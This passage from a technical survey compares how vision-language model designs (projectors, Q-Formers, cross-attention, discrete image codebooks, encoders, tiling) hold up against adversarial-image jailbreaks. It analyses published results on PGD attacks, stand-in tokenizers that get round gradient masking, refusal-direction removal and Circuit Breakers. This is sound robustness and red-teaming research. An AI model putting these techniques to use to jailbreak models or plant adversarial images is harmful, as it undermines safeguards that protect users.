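‖δ‖₂ ≈ Δ / ‖∇L(x)‖₂

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three parts:

∇L(x) = J_encᵀ J_conᵀ ∇ₕL

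J_enc describes how strongly the encoder's features respond to pixels, J_con how strongly the connector's output responds to features, and ∇ₕL how strongly the reply responds to that output. Only the product of these three terms matters to the attacker. A Q-Former reduces the number of rows in J_con, but the remaining entries can be larger. A language model that gets all its visual information from 32 tokens may also react more to each token than one that gets it from 576.

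An early result shows that a narrow connector can give little protection. Fox and colleagues recount that Schlarmann and Hein used image changes of 1/255 to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open version of DeepMind's Flamingo. In Flamingo's design, a resampler reduces each picture to 64 vectors, which the language model reads through cross-attention layers. OpenFlamingo thus combined two of the supposedly safer connectors, yet the smallest budget in common use was enough to control its captions. A jailbreak could need larger changes, because it has to overcome the model's refusals rather than alter a caption.

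### The distances of Carlini and colleagues

The best evidence for the bottleneck argument is the experiment in which Carlini and colleagues made four models write toxic phrases, with a 100 per cent success rate on each.

| Model | How image information reaches the language model | Mean Euclidean distance | Relative to LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | linear projector | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 1 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | Q-Former and linear layer | 2.51 ± 1.45 | 2.9 |
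| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | Q-Former and linear layer | 2.71 ± 2.12 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA Adapter | learned prompts inside the language model | 3.91 ± 0.36 | 4.5 |

The order fits the argument, since the model with the widest channel needed the smallest change. The ratios are well below the tenfold difference that Carlini and colleagues claim. The squared distances for LLaVA and the RLHF version of MiniGPT-4 do differ by a factor of about ten, which might be the source of that figure, though the paper doesn't explain it.

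MiniGPT-4's results also vary widely around their averages. If the ± values are standard deviations, some of its images probably needed changes no larger than LLaVA's did. A few prompts on which the optimizer made little progress for a long time could produce a difference of this kind.

Each run took up to 500 steps of a preset size and stopped at the first working image, not the nearest one, so the final distance depends partly on how many steps the run took and how direct its path was. If gradients through a Q-Former are noisier than those through a single matrix, the path to a working image will be longer even when the nearest one is equally close. A better optimizer might remove the resulting difference in distance.

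LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also differ in their encoders, which affects J_enc, and in whether the developers retrained the backbone, which affects ∇ₕL. A language model that has learned to rely on visual tokens may well respond more strongly to small changes in them, which would make LLaVA easier to attack regardless of its connector.

### Six models under the same attacks

MMJ-Bench, by Weng and colleagues, compares more models and measures success on harmful requests. Five of its tests used optimized images. Three of these used VisualAdv, the attack of Qi and colleagues, at different budgets. The other two used ImgJP, which optimizes one image on several MiniGPT models together, and AttackVLM, which estimates gradients by querying the target model many times. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the HarmBench classifier labeled successful, with averages over the five tests.

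| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 7B | MiniGPT-4 13B | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | MLP | MLP | Q-Former | Q-Former | Q-Former | resampler |
| VisualAdv, budget 16 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 38 | 27.5 | 48.5 | 13 |
| VisualAdv, budget 64 | 51 | 33.5 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 44 | 13 |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 48.5 | 33.5 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 65 | 9 |
| ImgJP | 57 | 30.5 | 43 | 51 | 60 | 11 |
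| AttackVLM | 62.5 | 25 | 27 | 44 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 55.5 | 31.2 | 40.2 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 10.7 |

The models' average rates don't group by connector type. The two LLaVA models both use an MLP, yet their averages are 24 points apart, and the averages of the three Q-Former models span 18 points. LLaVA-1.6 cuts large images into crops, so it passes up to five times as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5, and it had the lower rate in every row. Using GPT-4 as the judge changes the order of the averages only by swapping InstructBLIP and the smaller MiniGPT-4.

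Most of these rates measure transfer, because the VisualAdv images were generated on MiniGPT-4, or on InstructBLIP when MiniGPT-4 was the target. At a perturbation budget of 16, the images had their highest rate on LLaVA-1.5, although one would expect them to work best between models that share a Q-Former. Weng and colleagues report no rates with a harmless image, and in tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues a blank image alone raised LLaVA-1.5's rate by 39 points. Much of LLaVA-1.5's 58.5 per cent could therefore be compliance that any image would have produced.

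AttackVLM gives the fairest comparison of connectors because it attacked each target directly. LLaVA-1.5, with 576 visual tokens, and the larger MiniGPT-4, with 32, had the same rate of 62.5 per cent. However, AttackVLM uses estimated gradients, which are much weaker than exact ones, and the missing baseline affects this row too.

Qwen-VL's low rates are the most striking result and the easiest to misread. Poor image understanding doesn't explain them, since Qwen-VL had the highest score of the six models on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. Nor did it always refuse, since FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the picture, succeeded in 42 per cent of cases. The optimized attacks put the request in the text, where a safety-tuned language model is most likely to recognize it. The resampler may partly explain the low rates, but so may the Qwen-7B backbone or poor transfer. Safety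 tuning can have an effect this large. When Weng and colleagues fine-tuned both LLaVA models on safety examples, the success rate of all these images fell to zero, even though the type of connector stayed the same.

### Models that share a Q-Former

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 are nearly a controlled pair, because both took their encoder and Q-Former from BLIP-2 and can use the same frozen Vicuna. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) attacked the 13-billion-parameter versions of both, along with a LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat. The method changes the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then estimates the gradient from the difference between the two losses. Each model got 50,000 forward passes in total.

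With no limit on changes to the image, the attack succeeded on 83 per cent of 100 AdvBench requests for InstructBLIP, 73 per cent for LLaVA and 60 per cent for MiniGPT-4, as judged by people. LLaVA, which uses a linear projector, therefore falls between the two Q-Former models. The 23-point gap between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 is too large to be due to chance with 100 requests, and since both use a Q-Former, it must come from something other than the basic type of connector. Possible causes include InstructBLIP's training on many instruction datasets and its Q-Former, which takes the request as input. The order also changes with the attack. In Weng and colleagues' AttackVLM test, the success rate was lower on InstructBLIP than on both MiniGPT-4 models.

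A result from attacks on the vision encoder alone contradicts the bottleneck argument. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) perturbed images so that the encoder would no longer match them with their captions. They then asked the full models to describe the images and checked whether each description still matched the right caption. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the encoder and the full model lost under PGD at 8/255 and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalizes Euclidean distance.

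| Model | Encoder, PGD | Full model, PGD | Encoder, Carlini–Wagner | Full model, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (MLP) | 82% | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP (Q-Former) | 98% | 95% | 34% | 27% |
| BLIP-2 (Q-Former) | 98% | 96% | 34% | 29% |

Under PGD, the encoder explains much of the difference, since the attack hit EVA-CLIP harder than CLIP. Under Carlini–Wagner, the encoders lost similar amounts, but the Q-Former models lost almost three times as much of their accuracy as LLaVA-1.5. Taken at face value, this means the Q-Former passed on more of the damage than the MLP did.

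Cui and colleagues' comparison is hard to take at face value because the attacks differed. They used CLIP's text encoder to attack LLaVA's images, but the text encoder inside the Q-Former to attack the other models' images. The second attack may therefore have suited the connector as well as the encoder, which would put the Q-Former models at a disadvantage. The study also measured caption accuracy, which an image can reduce by shifting the visual tokens toward any wrong content, whereas a jailbreak image has to shift them toward a specific target.

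Results from the same study suggest that Q-Former models may rely less on a badly damaged image. When the prompt described the correct object, replacing the normal PGD attack with a stronger one lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 74 to 57 per cent but raised BLIP-2's from 88 to 95 per cent. Cui and colleagues suspect that the Q-Former blends text with the image and lets the text dominate. That could be right for InstructBLIP, but the rise occurred on BLIP-2, whose Q-Former doesn't read the prompt when the model answers. More likely, the language model learned to fall back on the text when the visual tokens made no sense. This wouldn't stop an attacker who optimizes through the whole model, because the optimizer would look for visual tokens that the language model doesn't ignore.

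### Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA

Fox and colleagues published the most direct comparison for cross-attention in December 2025. They used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter backbone and Llama 3.2 Vision with an 8-billion-parameter one, on 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset. They tried only to make the answers wrong, and no request was harmful.

Without an attack, LLaVA answered 87.4 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 42.8 per cent. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, then as a share of the original accuracy.

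| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.0 (8%) | 6.6 (15%) |
| 8/255 | 8.4 (10%) | 9.8 (23%) |
| 16/255 | 10.6 (12%) | 6.6 (15%) |
| 128/255 | 20.0 (23%) | 5.4 (13%) |
| 255/255 | 36.0 (41%) | 10.2 (25%) |

Llama's accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points, at a budget of 4/255, while LLaVA's fell by as much as 36 points, when every pixel could take any value. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is more robust than LLaVA and suggest several reasons, including its cross-attention layers, its larger encoder and its billions of training images. As a share of original accuracy, however, Llama lost more than LLaVA at each budget up to 16/255 in the table, and its advantage appears only with larger changes that anyone would notice.

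Even that advantage is doubtful. A competent attack should do at least as much damage with a larger perturbation budget, but Llama lost 10.4 points at 4/255 and only 5.4 at 128/255, which suggests that the optimizer failed. It ran for only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest, while Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 500. With 500 questions, sampling error of 3 to 4 points also makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

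The low baseline is a bigger problem. Meta reports 75.2 per cent for Llama on this dataset, and Fox and colleagues think their prompt format or image processing probably caused the shortfall. They call the model "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", which matches neither of the sizes Meta released (11 and 90 billion total parameters), so it isn't clear whether they ran the instruction-tuned version. Models can guess many VQA answers from the question alone. If Llama was mostly guessing, an attack had little visual understanding to disrupt, which would explain why its accuracy stayed flat.

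Cross-attention gave no visible protection in the white-box jailbreak tests of Rahmatullaev and colleagues. Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention, ended with a slightly higher rate of unsafe replies than LLaVA-1.5. The two models also differ in their encoders and backbones, but the result still shows that robust answers about photographs, if Llama gives them, don't imply robust refusals.

### The experiment that is missing

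All these comparisons change several parts of a model at once. Searches of the literature found no experiment that varies only the connector and then attacks the resulting models. The closest is *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024), which compares encoders on the same Vicuna backbone and also varies the resolution, the size of the language model and the number of encoders, but not the connector.

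Even without such an experiment, it is safe to conclude that no connector type is a defence by itself, because attackers with the weights have jailbroken models using every kind described here or made them give wrong answers. Nor does the token count predict how well a model will resist attack. A Q-Former may still make attacks several times harder, as the distances reported by Carlini and colleagues suggest. It may also make them easier, with other differences between the models hiding the effect, which would fit the captioning results of Cui and colleagues.

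The missing experiment would take little compute. LLaVA-1.5's developers report that it trains in about a day on a single machine with eight A100 processors. A researcher could combine the same encoder and the same Vicuna with an MLP, a token-merging MLP, and query transformers with 32, 64 and 256 queries, train all of them on the same data, and attack each at several small perturbation budgets. Making the models equally good at ordinary visual tasks would be harder, since a query transformer may need more training than an MLP. A language model that had learned to ignore a poorly trained connector would look robust only because it wasn't using the image, as may have happened with Llama in the comparison with LLaVA.

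## Models that turn images into discrete tokens

The connectors described so far all pass continuous values to the language model. Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models that Meta released in 2024, instead converts each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a text tokenizer does with a sentence.

### How the codebook works

An encoder network turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each. The tokenizer then replaces every vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 8,192 vectors, a size that *MoMa* (2024), a paper on a later model with the same design, gives for Chameleon. If hᵢ is the encoder's vector at position i and eₖ is the codebook's entry number k, the image token is

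qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖₂

The language model receives only the number qᵢ and looks up an embedding for it, as it does for a word.

The codebook divides the space of possible vectors into cells, one around each entry. Moving hᵢ within a cell doesn't change the token, so the token's derivative is zero there. At the border between two cells, the token changes abruptly and the derivative does not exist. A zero derivative at this step makes the gradient at the pixels zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

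This replacement, called quantization, also stops an image from producing embeddings between those in the vocabulary. But the image can still carry plenty of information. Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so 1,024 image tokens hold up to 13,312 bits, although the encoder can't produce every combination. Twenty text tokens from Chameleon's vocabulary of 65,536 hold at most 320 bits. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used optimized text of that length to jailbreak Chameleon on most of their test requests. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to protect the model.

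### Gradient masking

If PGD fails on Chameleon, either no image in the allowed set B makes the model comply, or such images exist and gradient masking prevents the optimizer from finding them. In the second case, an attacker with a better search method could still jailbreak the model.

Research on image classifiers established this distinction. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied the term to a whole group of defences and showed a way around them: the attacker trains a substitute model that has useful gradients, makes adversarial images on it, and uses them on the defended model. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple example. Take a fragile network g and round its input first:

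f(x) = g(h(x)),  with  h(x) = ⌈c·x⌉ / c

With c = 255, h rounds pixel values to about the precision of ordinary image files. The combined network f is practically as fragile as g, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it would appear highly robust in a gradient-based test.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference also relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Thermometer encoding, one of the six, is the closest precedent for Chameleon's codebook. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack at a budget of about 8/255. When Athalye and colleagues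 replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation for the backward pass only, accuracy fell to zero.

### The attack on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues applied this idea to Chameleon. They trained two kinds of small two-layer network as differentiable stand-ins for the codebook step, so that gradients can reach the pixels again. The embedding stand-in maps each encoder vector straight to an embedding for the language model. The weighted stand-in assigns a weight to each possible token and passes the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings to the language model.

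They attacked the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 80 harmful requests, optimizing a separate image for each request with no limit on how much the pixels could change. For comparison, they optimized text with GCG, a standard method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. As the key control, they then removed the stand-in and gave the finished images to the unmodified model.

| Attack | Success with the stand-in | Success with the real tokenizer |
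|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% |
| Image, embedding stand-in | 70.0% | 0% |
| Image, weighted stand-in | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Optimized text | – | 63.8% |

The embedding stand-in has the same form as the MLP projector in LLaVA-1.5. With it in place, Chameleon is in effect a model with continuous visual tokens, and the 70 per cent applies to that altered model. The optimizer could use embeddings that match no codebook entry, which the real tokenizer never produces. The weighted stand-in stays closer to the real tokens because it can only mix their embeddings, which probably explains why its images still worked on 38 of the 80 requests.

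Those 38 images show that adversarial images for the real Chameleon exist and that an attacker with the weights can find them. The drop from 71.3 to 47.5 per cent suggests that quantization makes the search harder, but a better attack might close the gap. Rando and colleagues appear to have used the stand-in for both the forward run and the gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that this often works far less well than keeping the real step in the forward run. The result also depended on a setting that controls how evenly the weighted stand-in spreads its weights. Across the values that Rando and colleagues tried, success with the real tokenizer ranged from 0 to 47.5 per cent, so testing only the worst value would have made Chameleon look immune.

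The control also changes the comparison with text. Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform optimized text and need about a third of the computation. With the stand-in, images succeed on only five or six more requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. On the real model, text had the higher success rate, at 63.8 per cent compared with 47.5 per cent for images. An attacker running a private copy could keep the stand-in, but could also alter the model in a more effective way. Rando and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with refusal from the model's internal states, which gave a success rate of up to 81.3 per cent without any image.

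One universal image, optimized on ten requests through the embedding stand-in, worked on 72.5 per cent of the 80 test requests, and another, made through the weighted stand-in, worked on 53.8 per cent. The paper gives no rates for these images with the real tokenizer, and none of the universal images worked on the larger Chameleon.

### Circuit Breakers

Rando and colleagues then repeated the attacks on a version of Chameleon with Circuit Breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Ordinary safety tuning teaches a model to begin its reply with a refusal. Circuit Breakers instead changes what happens inside the model once it starts to write harmful text. Training uses two sets of examples. On harmful replies, it penalizes any similarity between the model's new internal states and its old ones:

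L = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

A separate term keeps the new states close to the old ones on harmless text. A model that gets past its refusal should then become incoherent rather than finish a harmful answer. This weakens attacks that optimize only the opening of a reply.

The training examples for Chameleon were all text, but the defence also worked against image attacks. The image attacks in the table use the stand-ins, and Rando and colleagues optimized each attack against the defended model.

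| Attack | Success before | Refusals before | Success after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 77.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| Image, embedding stand-in | 70.0% | 16.3% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| Image, weighted stand-in | 71.3% | 13.8% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Optimized text | 63.8% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 37.5% |

Many of the remaining replies were broken. With the weighted stand-in, at least 34 per cent of the defended model's replies were neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks, compared with at least 15 per cent before the defence was added. For optimized text, the share rose from at least 14 to at least 52 per cent. Rando and colleagues write that Circuit Breakers often made the model unusable, with replies full of special characters. The automatic judges sometimes mistook such replies for jailbreaks, so the researchers stopped counting any reply with more than 15 special characters as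 a success.

Answering an attack with gibberish does not harm honest users, but answering harmless requests that way would, and Rando and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. On harmful requests without an attack, the share of replies that were neither refusals nor jailbreaks hardly changed with the defence. Zou and colleagues report that the text models they treated did almost as well on ordinary benchmarks as before. The low success rates may also be partly due to the attack's objective, which still rewarded only an affirmative opening. An attack optimized for a complete, coherent answer would test the defence more severely.

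### Later models with codebooks

Chameleon was the only open early-fusion family when Rando and colleagues wrote. Since then, developers have used terms such as "natively multimodal" for different kinds of models. Meta describes Llama 4 as natively multimodal and early-fusion, but a vision encoder supplies its image features as continuous vectors. InternVL3's developers use "native" to mean that they trained the model on text and images together, and it keeps an encoder and an MLP projector. Neither model turns images into discrete tokens, so gradients pass through both in the ordinary way. Show-o and UniTok-MLLM read discrete image tokens, as Chameleon does.

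A codebook can also be added to an existing design, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Q-MLLM* to defend a LLaVA-style model. Images optimized with no limit on pixel changes succeeded on 73.8 per cent of 520 harmful requests with LLaVA-1.5 and on none with Q-MLLM. For a classifier, Athalye and colleagues treat the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign of gradient masking, since the attacker could simply supply a picture of something else. An unlimited jailbreak attack is not guaranteed to succeed in the same way, because a model could refuse whatever the picture shows. Still, a rate of zero is suspicious when 47.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Chameleon, which also uses a codebook.

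Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the codebook blocking gradients, which would make working adversarial images harder to find but would not show that none exist. The attacker's loss fell for about 250 steps before it stalled, so some gradient seems to have reached the pixels, though they do not explain how in the main text. Training Q-MLLM requires an approximate gradient through the codebook, which an attacker could also use, but the main experiments include no attack designed with the codebook in mind. Q-MLLM also has a filter that rejects some images and a different language backbone from LLaVA-1.5, so the codebook isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

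Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked UniTok-MLLM, a model built on Llama 2 that answers questions about images. They used the kind of approximate gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The model's average accuracy on three question sets fell from 66.9 per cent to 10.0 per cent at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and to 6.4 per cent at 4/255. Small perturbations also made it write captions chosen by the attacker, including insults and a request to transfer money. These tests did not measure compliance with harmful requests, but they show that a codebook may offer little resistance to small changes when the attacker has usable gradients.

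Small perturbations easily change an image's tokens, although all vectors within a codebook cell yield the same token. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that even failed attacks at 4/255 changed about 125 of the 128 tokens that another tokenizer, TiTok, produces for each image. Neighbouring codebook entries often have nearly the same effect on the model, so swapping one for another may do no harm.

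The effect of an attack depends on how far it moves the vectors. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on a version of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, that uses a discrete tokenizer. Both attacks changed practically all the tokens, and neither used the language model's gradients. One stopped pushing a vector once its token had changed, and it left 98 per cent of answers intact. The other kept pushing and moved the vectors about twice as far, after which only 1 per cent of answers were still correct. The sample was small, at 99 answers, but the difference is large.

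The encoder in front of the codebook is therefore an obvious place to add protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained UniTok's encoder to give nearly the same vectors for perturbed images as for clean ones. Training with perturbations of up to 8/255 raised UniTok-MLLM's accuracy on images perturbed by up to 2/255 from 10.0 to 47.1 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 66.9 to 59.1 per cent. They left the codebook and the language model unchanged, so the whole gain came from the encoder.

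## Vision encoders, image resolution and tiling

The result for UniTok-MLLM shows that strengthening the encoder can help a great deal, but most open VLMs use encoders that were not trained to resist attacks. Developers choose the encoder and its input image size for accuracy on normal pictures, so any effect on susceptibility is accidental.

### Four encoders with the same language model

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues compared VLMs that share a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone but use different vision encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captioned images, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth encoder, a classifier, on labelled ImageNet photographs. The study also includes models with different image resolutions or two combined encoders.

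The attacks aimed to spoil captions and answers rather than jailbreak the models. With full access to the weights, the researchers searched for the perturbation that made the correct text least likely, on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of human-written captions and can exceed 100. At 8/255, the CLIP model's score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, fell from 116.4 to 94.2 with a single gradient step, to 13.4 with 100 steps of PGD, and to 6.3 with 100 steps of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. The table gives COCO scores under APGD.

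| Encoder and input size | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.4 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | 104.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet classifier, 224 pixels | 101.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.0 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

At 8/255, all four of the 224-pixel models are nearly useless, and the differences between them mean little. At 4/255, CLIP keeps three quarters of its score and SigLIP keeps half, while DINOv2 and the ImageNet classifier keep 5 per cent or less. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues suspect that CLIP and SigLIP benefit from the wider range of internet pictures they saw in training. Learning from captions may matter just as much, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

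Spoiled captions are also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because a jailbreak needs a more specific shift in the features. An encoder whose features shift easily helps the attacker in both cases, but the ranking of encoders by vulnerability may differ between the two.

### Adding a second encoder

Some VLMs use two encoders, but the second may not compensate when an attack fools the first. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues paired DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP and perturbed only the copy of the image sent to DINOv2. At 8/255, the COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 with CLIP and from 125.9 to 25.2 with SigLIP. A real attacker has to supply the same image to both encoders, but would have no reason to keep one copy clean.

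In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when both encoders received the same perturbed image. LLaVA with an encoder trained to resist perturbations scored 93.2 on COCO at 4/255. Adding ordinary CLIP alongside that encoder lowered the score to 18.1, not much better than the 12.4 with CLIP alone. The language model had learned to use features from both encoders, so an attacker could still exploit CLIP's.

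### What more pixels give the attacker

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, and one of 336 × 336 has 338,688, which is 2.25 times as many. If each value may move by ε, the largest possible Euclidean distance from the original is

ε · √n

At 8/255 this comes to about 12.2 for the smaller image and 18.3 for the larger one, or 1.5 times as much.

How much this helps depends on the gradient. For small changes, the most that an attacker can alter the loss is

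ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| = ε · n · g

where g is the average size of the gradient at one colour value. If g were the same at both resolutions, the attacker would gain a factor of 2.25. It probably shrinks, because each pixel covers a smaller part of the scene. If it shrinks in proportion to n, the attacker gains nothing. If the model reacts equally strongly to random noise at both sizes, g shrinks with √n and the gain is 1.5.

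Each CLIP patch contains 588 colour values at either image size, so the attacker has about the same control over each visual token but can alter 576 tokens at the larger size instead of 256.

The results at a budget of 4/255 fit this reasoning. The 224-pixel CLIP model keeps a score of 87.1 and the 336-pixel model 30.2, and the gap between SigLIP at 224 and 384 pixels is nearly as large. But at 8/255 the CLIP ranking flips, with the 336-pixel model keeping 12.5 and the 224-pixel model 6.3. The same flip occurs on four of the six datasets. SigLIP's ranking on COCO stays the same at every budget, so a general effect of resolution is unlikely to explain the flip.

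A better explanation is that the attack on the 336-pixel model was too weak. The model's score rises from 12.5 to 13.9 when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, which shouldn't happen with an effective attack. At 4/255, plain PGD lowers the score to 18.5, further than the supposedly stronger APGD does. A later test supports this explanation. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also ran 100 steps of APGD against LLaVA with the 336-pixel CLIP, and measured scores of 12.9 at 4/255 and 6.3 at 8/255. The 224-pixel model also scores 6.3 at 8/255, so the larger input no longer has an advantage at that budget. The exact match is partly luck, because they trained their LLaVA somewhat differently and used 500 images.

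The 87.1 for the smaller input may be just as unreliable. The fall from 87 to 6 when the budget doubles is so steep that a better attack might have lowered the score much more at 4/255. Two other details reduce confidence in the study. At 4/255 and 16/255, the rows for a larger language model repeat most of the smaller one's figures to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The attacks also seem to have depended on the exact wording of the prompt, since adding random characters before it raised the attacked 336-pixel model's COCO score from 12.5 to 94.6.

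If random characters can restore most of the caption, the encoder must still have passed on most of the image. The attack had probably found image features that misled the language model only with one particular prompt. But when Malik, Shamshad and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger sequence of attacks at 4/255, the same kind of prompt change raised ordinary LLaVA's score only from 3.0 to at most 5.3.

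Fox and colleagues cite the resolution experiment as evidence that higher resolution doesn't improve robustness, which seems safe to conclude. Arithmetic and large score gaps at 4/255 also support the claim that higher resolution makes a model easier to attack, but the experiment needs repeating with stronger attacks at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, where the scores haven't yet collapsed.

### How tiling works

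An encoder with a fixed input size has to shrink large pictures, and small print then becomes unreadable. LLaVA-NeXT, also known as LLaVA-1.6, avoids this by cutting the picture into tiles. *Shape and Substance* (2026), a study of how the processing of an image can leak information about it, describes the method, which its developers call AnyRes:

1. The model picks the grid of tiles whose shape is closest to that of the picture and resizes the picture to fit.
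2. It cuts the picture along the grid, and the encoder processes each tile separately.
3. It also shrinks the whole picture to the size of one tile and encodes that as an overview, so that objects split between tiles remain recognizable.
4. The connector converts the features of every view into visual tokens, which enter the language model as one sequence.

A tall phone photograph typically gets a 1 × 2 grid, and a square document gets a 2 × 2 grid. Including the overview, that makes three views for the photograph and five for the document. Each 336 × 336 pixel view has 576 tokens, so the totals are 1,728 and 2,880 tokens before the model removes padding and adds line-break markers.

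Llama 3.2 Vision uses up to four tiles of 560 × 560 pixels and no separate overview. Each tile yields 1,600 patch features and one summary vector. Qwen2-VL's encoder takes the whole picture without tiling, at close to its original size, with each side rounded to a multiple of 28 pixels. The connector makes one token for each square of 28 × 28 pixels. The table shows how the models handle a picture of 672 × 672 pixels. The figures for Llama and Qwen are commonly cited values.

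| Model | What the encoder receives | Vectors available to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | one 336 × 336 image | 576 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | four 336 × 336 tiles and an overview | 2,880 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | four 560 × 560 tiles, after enlargement | 6,404 |
| Qwen2-VL | one 672 × 672 image | 576 |

### More room or a more brittle attack

Tiling gives an attacker more values to change. The 672 × 672 picture has about 1.35 million colour values, four times as many as LLaVA-1.5's encoder receives. LLaVA-NeXT's tiles also preserve fine noise that LLaVA-1.5 loses when it shrinks the picture. Cutting and resizing are linear, so gradients pass through them, and an attacker can optimize the original picture through all five views at once.

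The views do compete for the same budget. Suppose that shrinking averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, and that the attacker changes the four values in a block by a, b, c and d. The overview then changes by

(a + b + c + d) / 4

The overview shifts by the full ε only if all four changes equal ε, which leaves no room for a finer pattern in the tile. This constraint matters little if the attacker doesn't need to control every view. The tiles supply 2,304 of LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880 tokens, and the tests with two encoders suggest that corrupting one source can be enough.

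Adversarial images are arguably brittle because a perturbation has to line up with the patches it was made for. If a website resizes the picture, the model may split it into a different grid, which moves every patch border. An attacker who runs the model privately avoids this by supplying the picture at exactly the right size. Resizing could ruin the attack for someone who plants a picture online, unless they optimize the perturbation over several sizes and crops.

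Experiments with altered images confirm that jailbreak images are somewhat brittle, though not in tiling models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that its jailbreak images succeeded on 92 per cent of test requests to Qwen-VL. Resizing and cropping the images noticeably lowered that rate, and blurring or JPEG compression reduced it to a low level, while slight random noise had little effect. The high rate on unaltered images also suggests that the low success rates on Qwen-VL in the tests by Weng and colleagues came largely from poor transfer.

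Stronger noise has a larger effect. Malik, Naseer and Khan added random noise to perturbed images before passing them to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The model's scores rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The cosine similarity between the features of perturbed and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise still helped against an attack that averaged its gradients over many random draws of noise, but the researchers say the benefit doesn't extend to attackers who adapt fully to the defence. They present it as protection against attackers who don't know what happens to the image before the model receives it.

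Literature searches turned up no study that tested tiling directly by attacking the same model with tiling switched on and off. The closest evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who found a lower attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6 than on LLaVA-1.5. However, that was mostly a test of transfer, and the two models also differ in their training data.

### Attacking the encoder alone

Another way to find out how much of the weakness lies in the encoder is to attack it without using the rest of the model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did this in August 2026 with four recent open VLMs. In the targeted version, they altered a source picture until its encoder features resembled those of an unrelated target picture:

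minimize over δ:  ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_target)‖²,  with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

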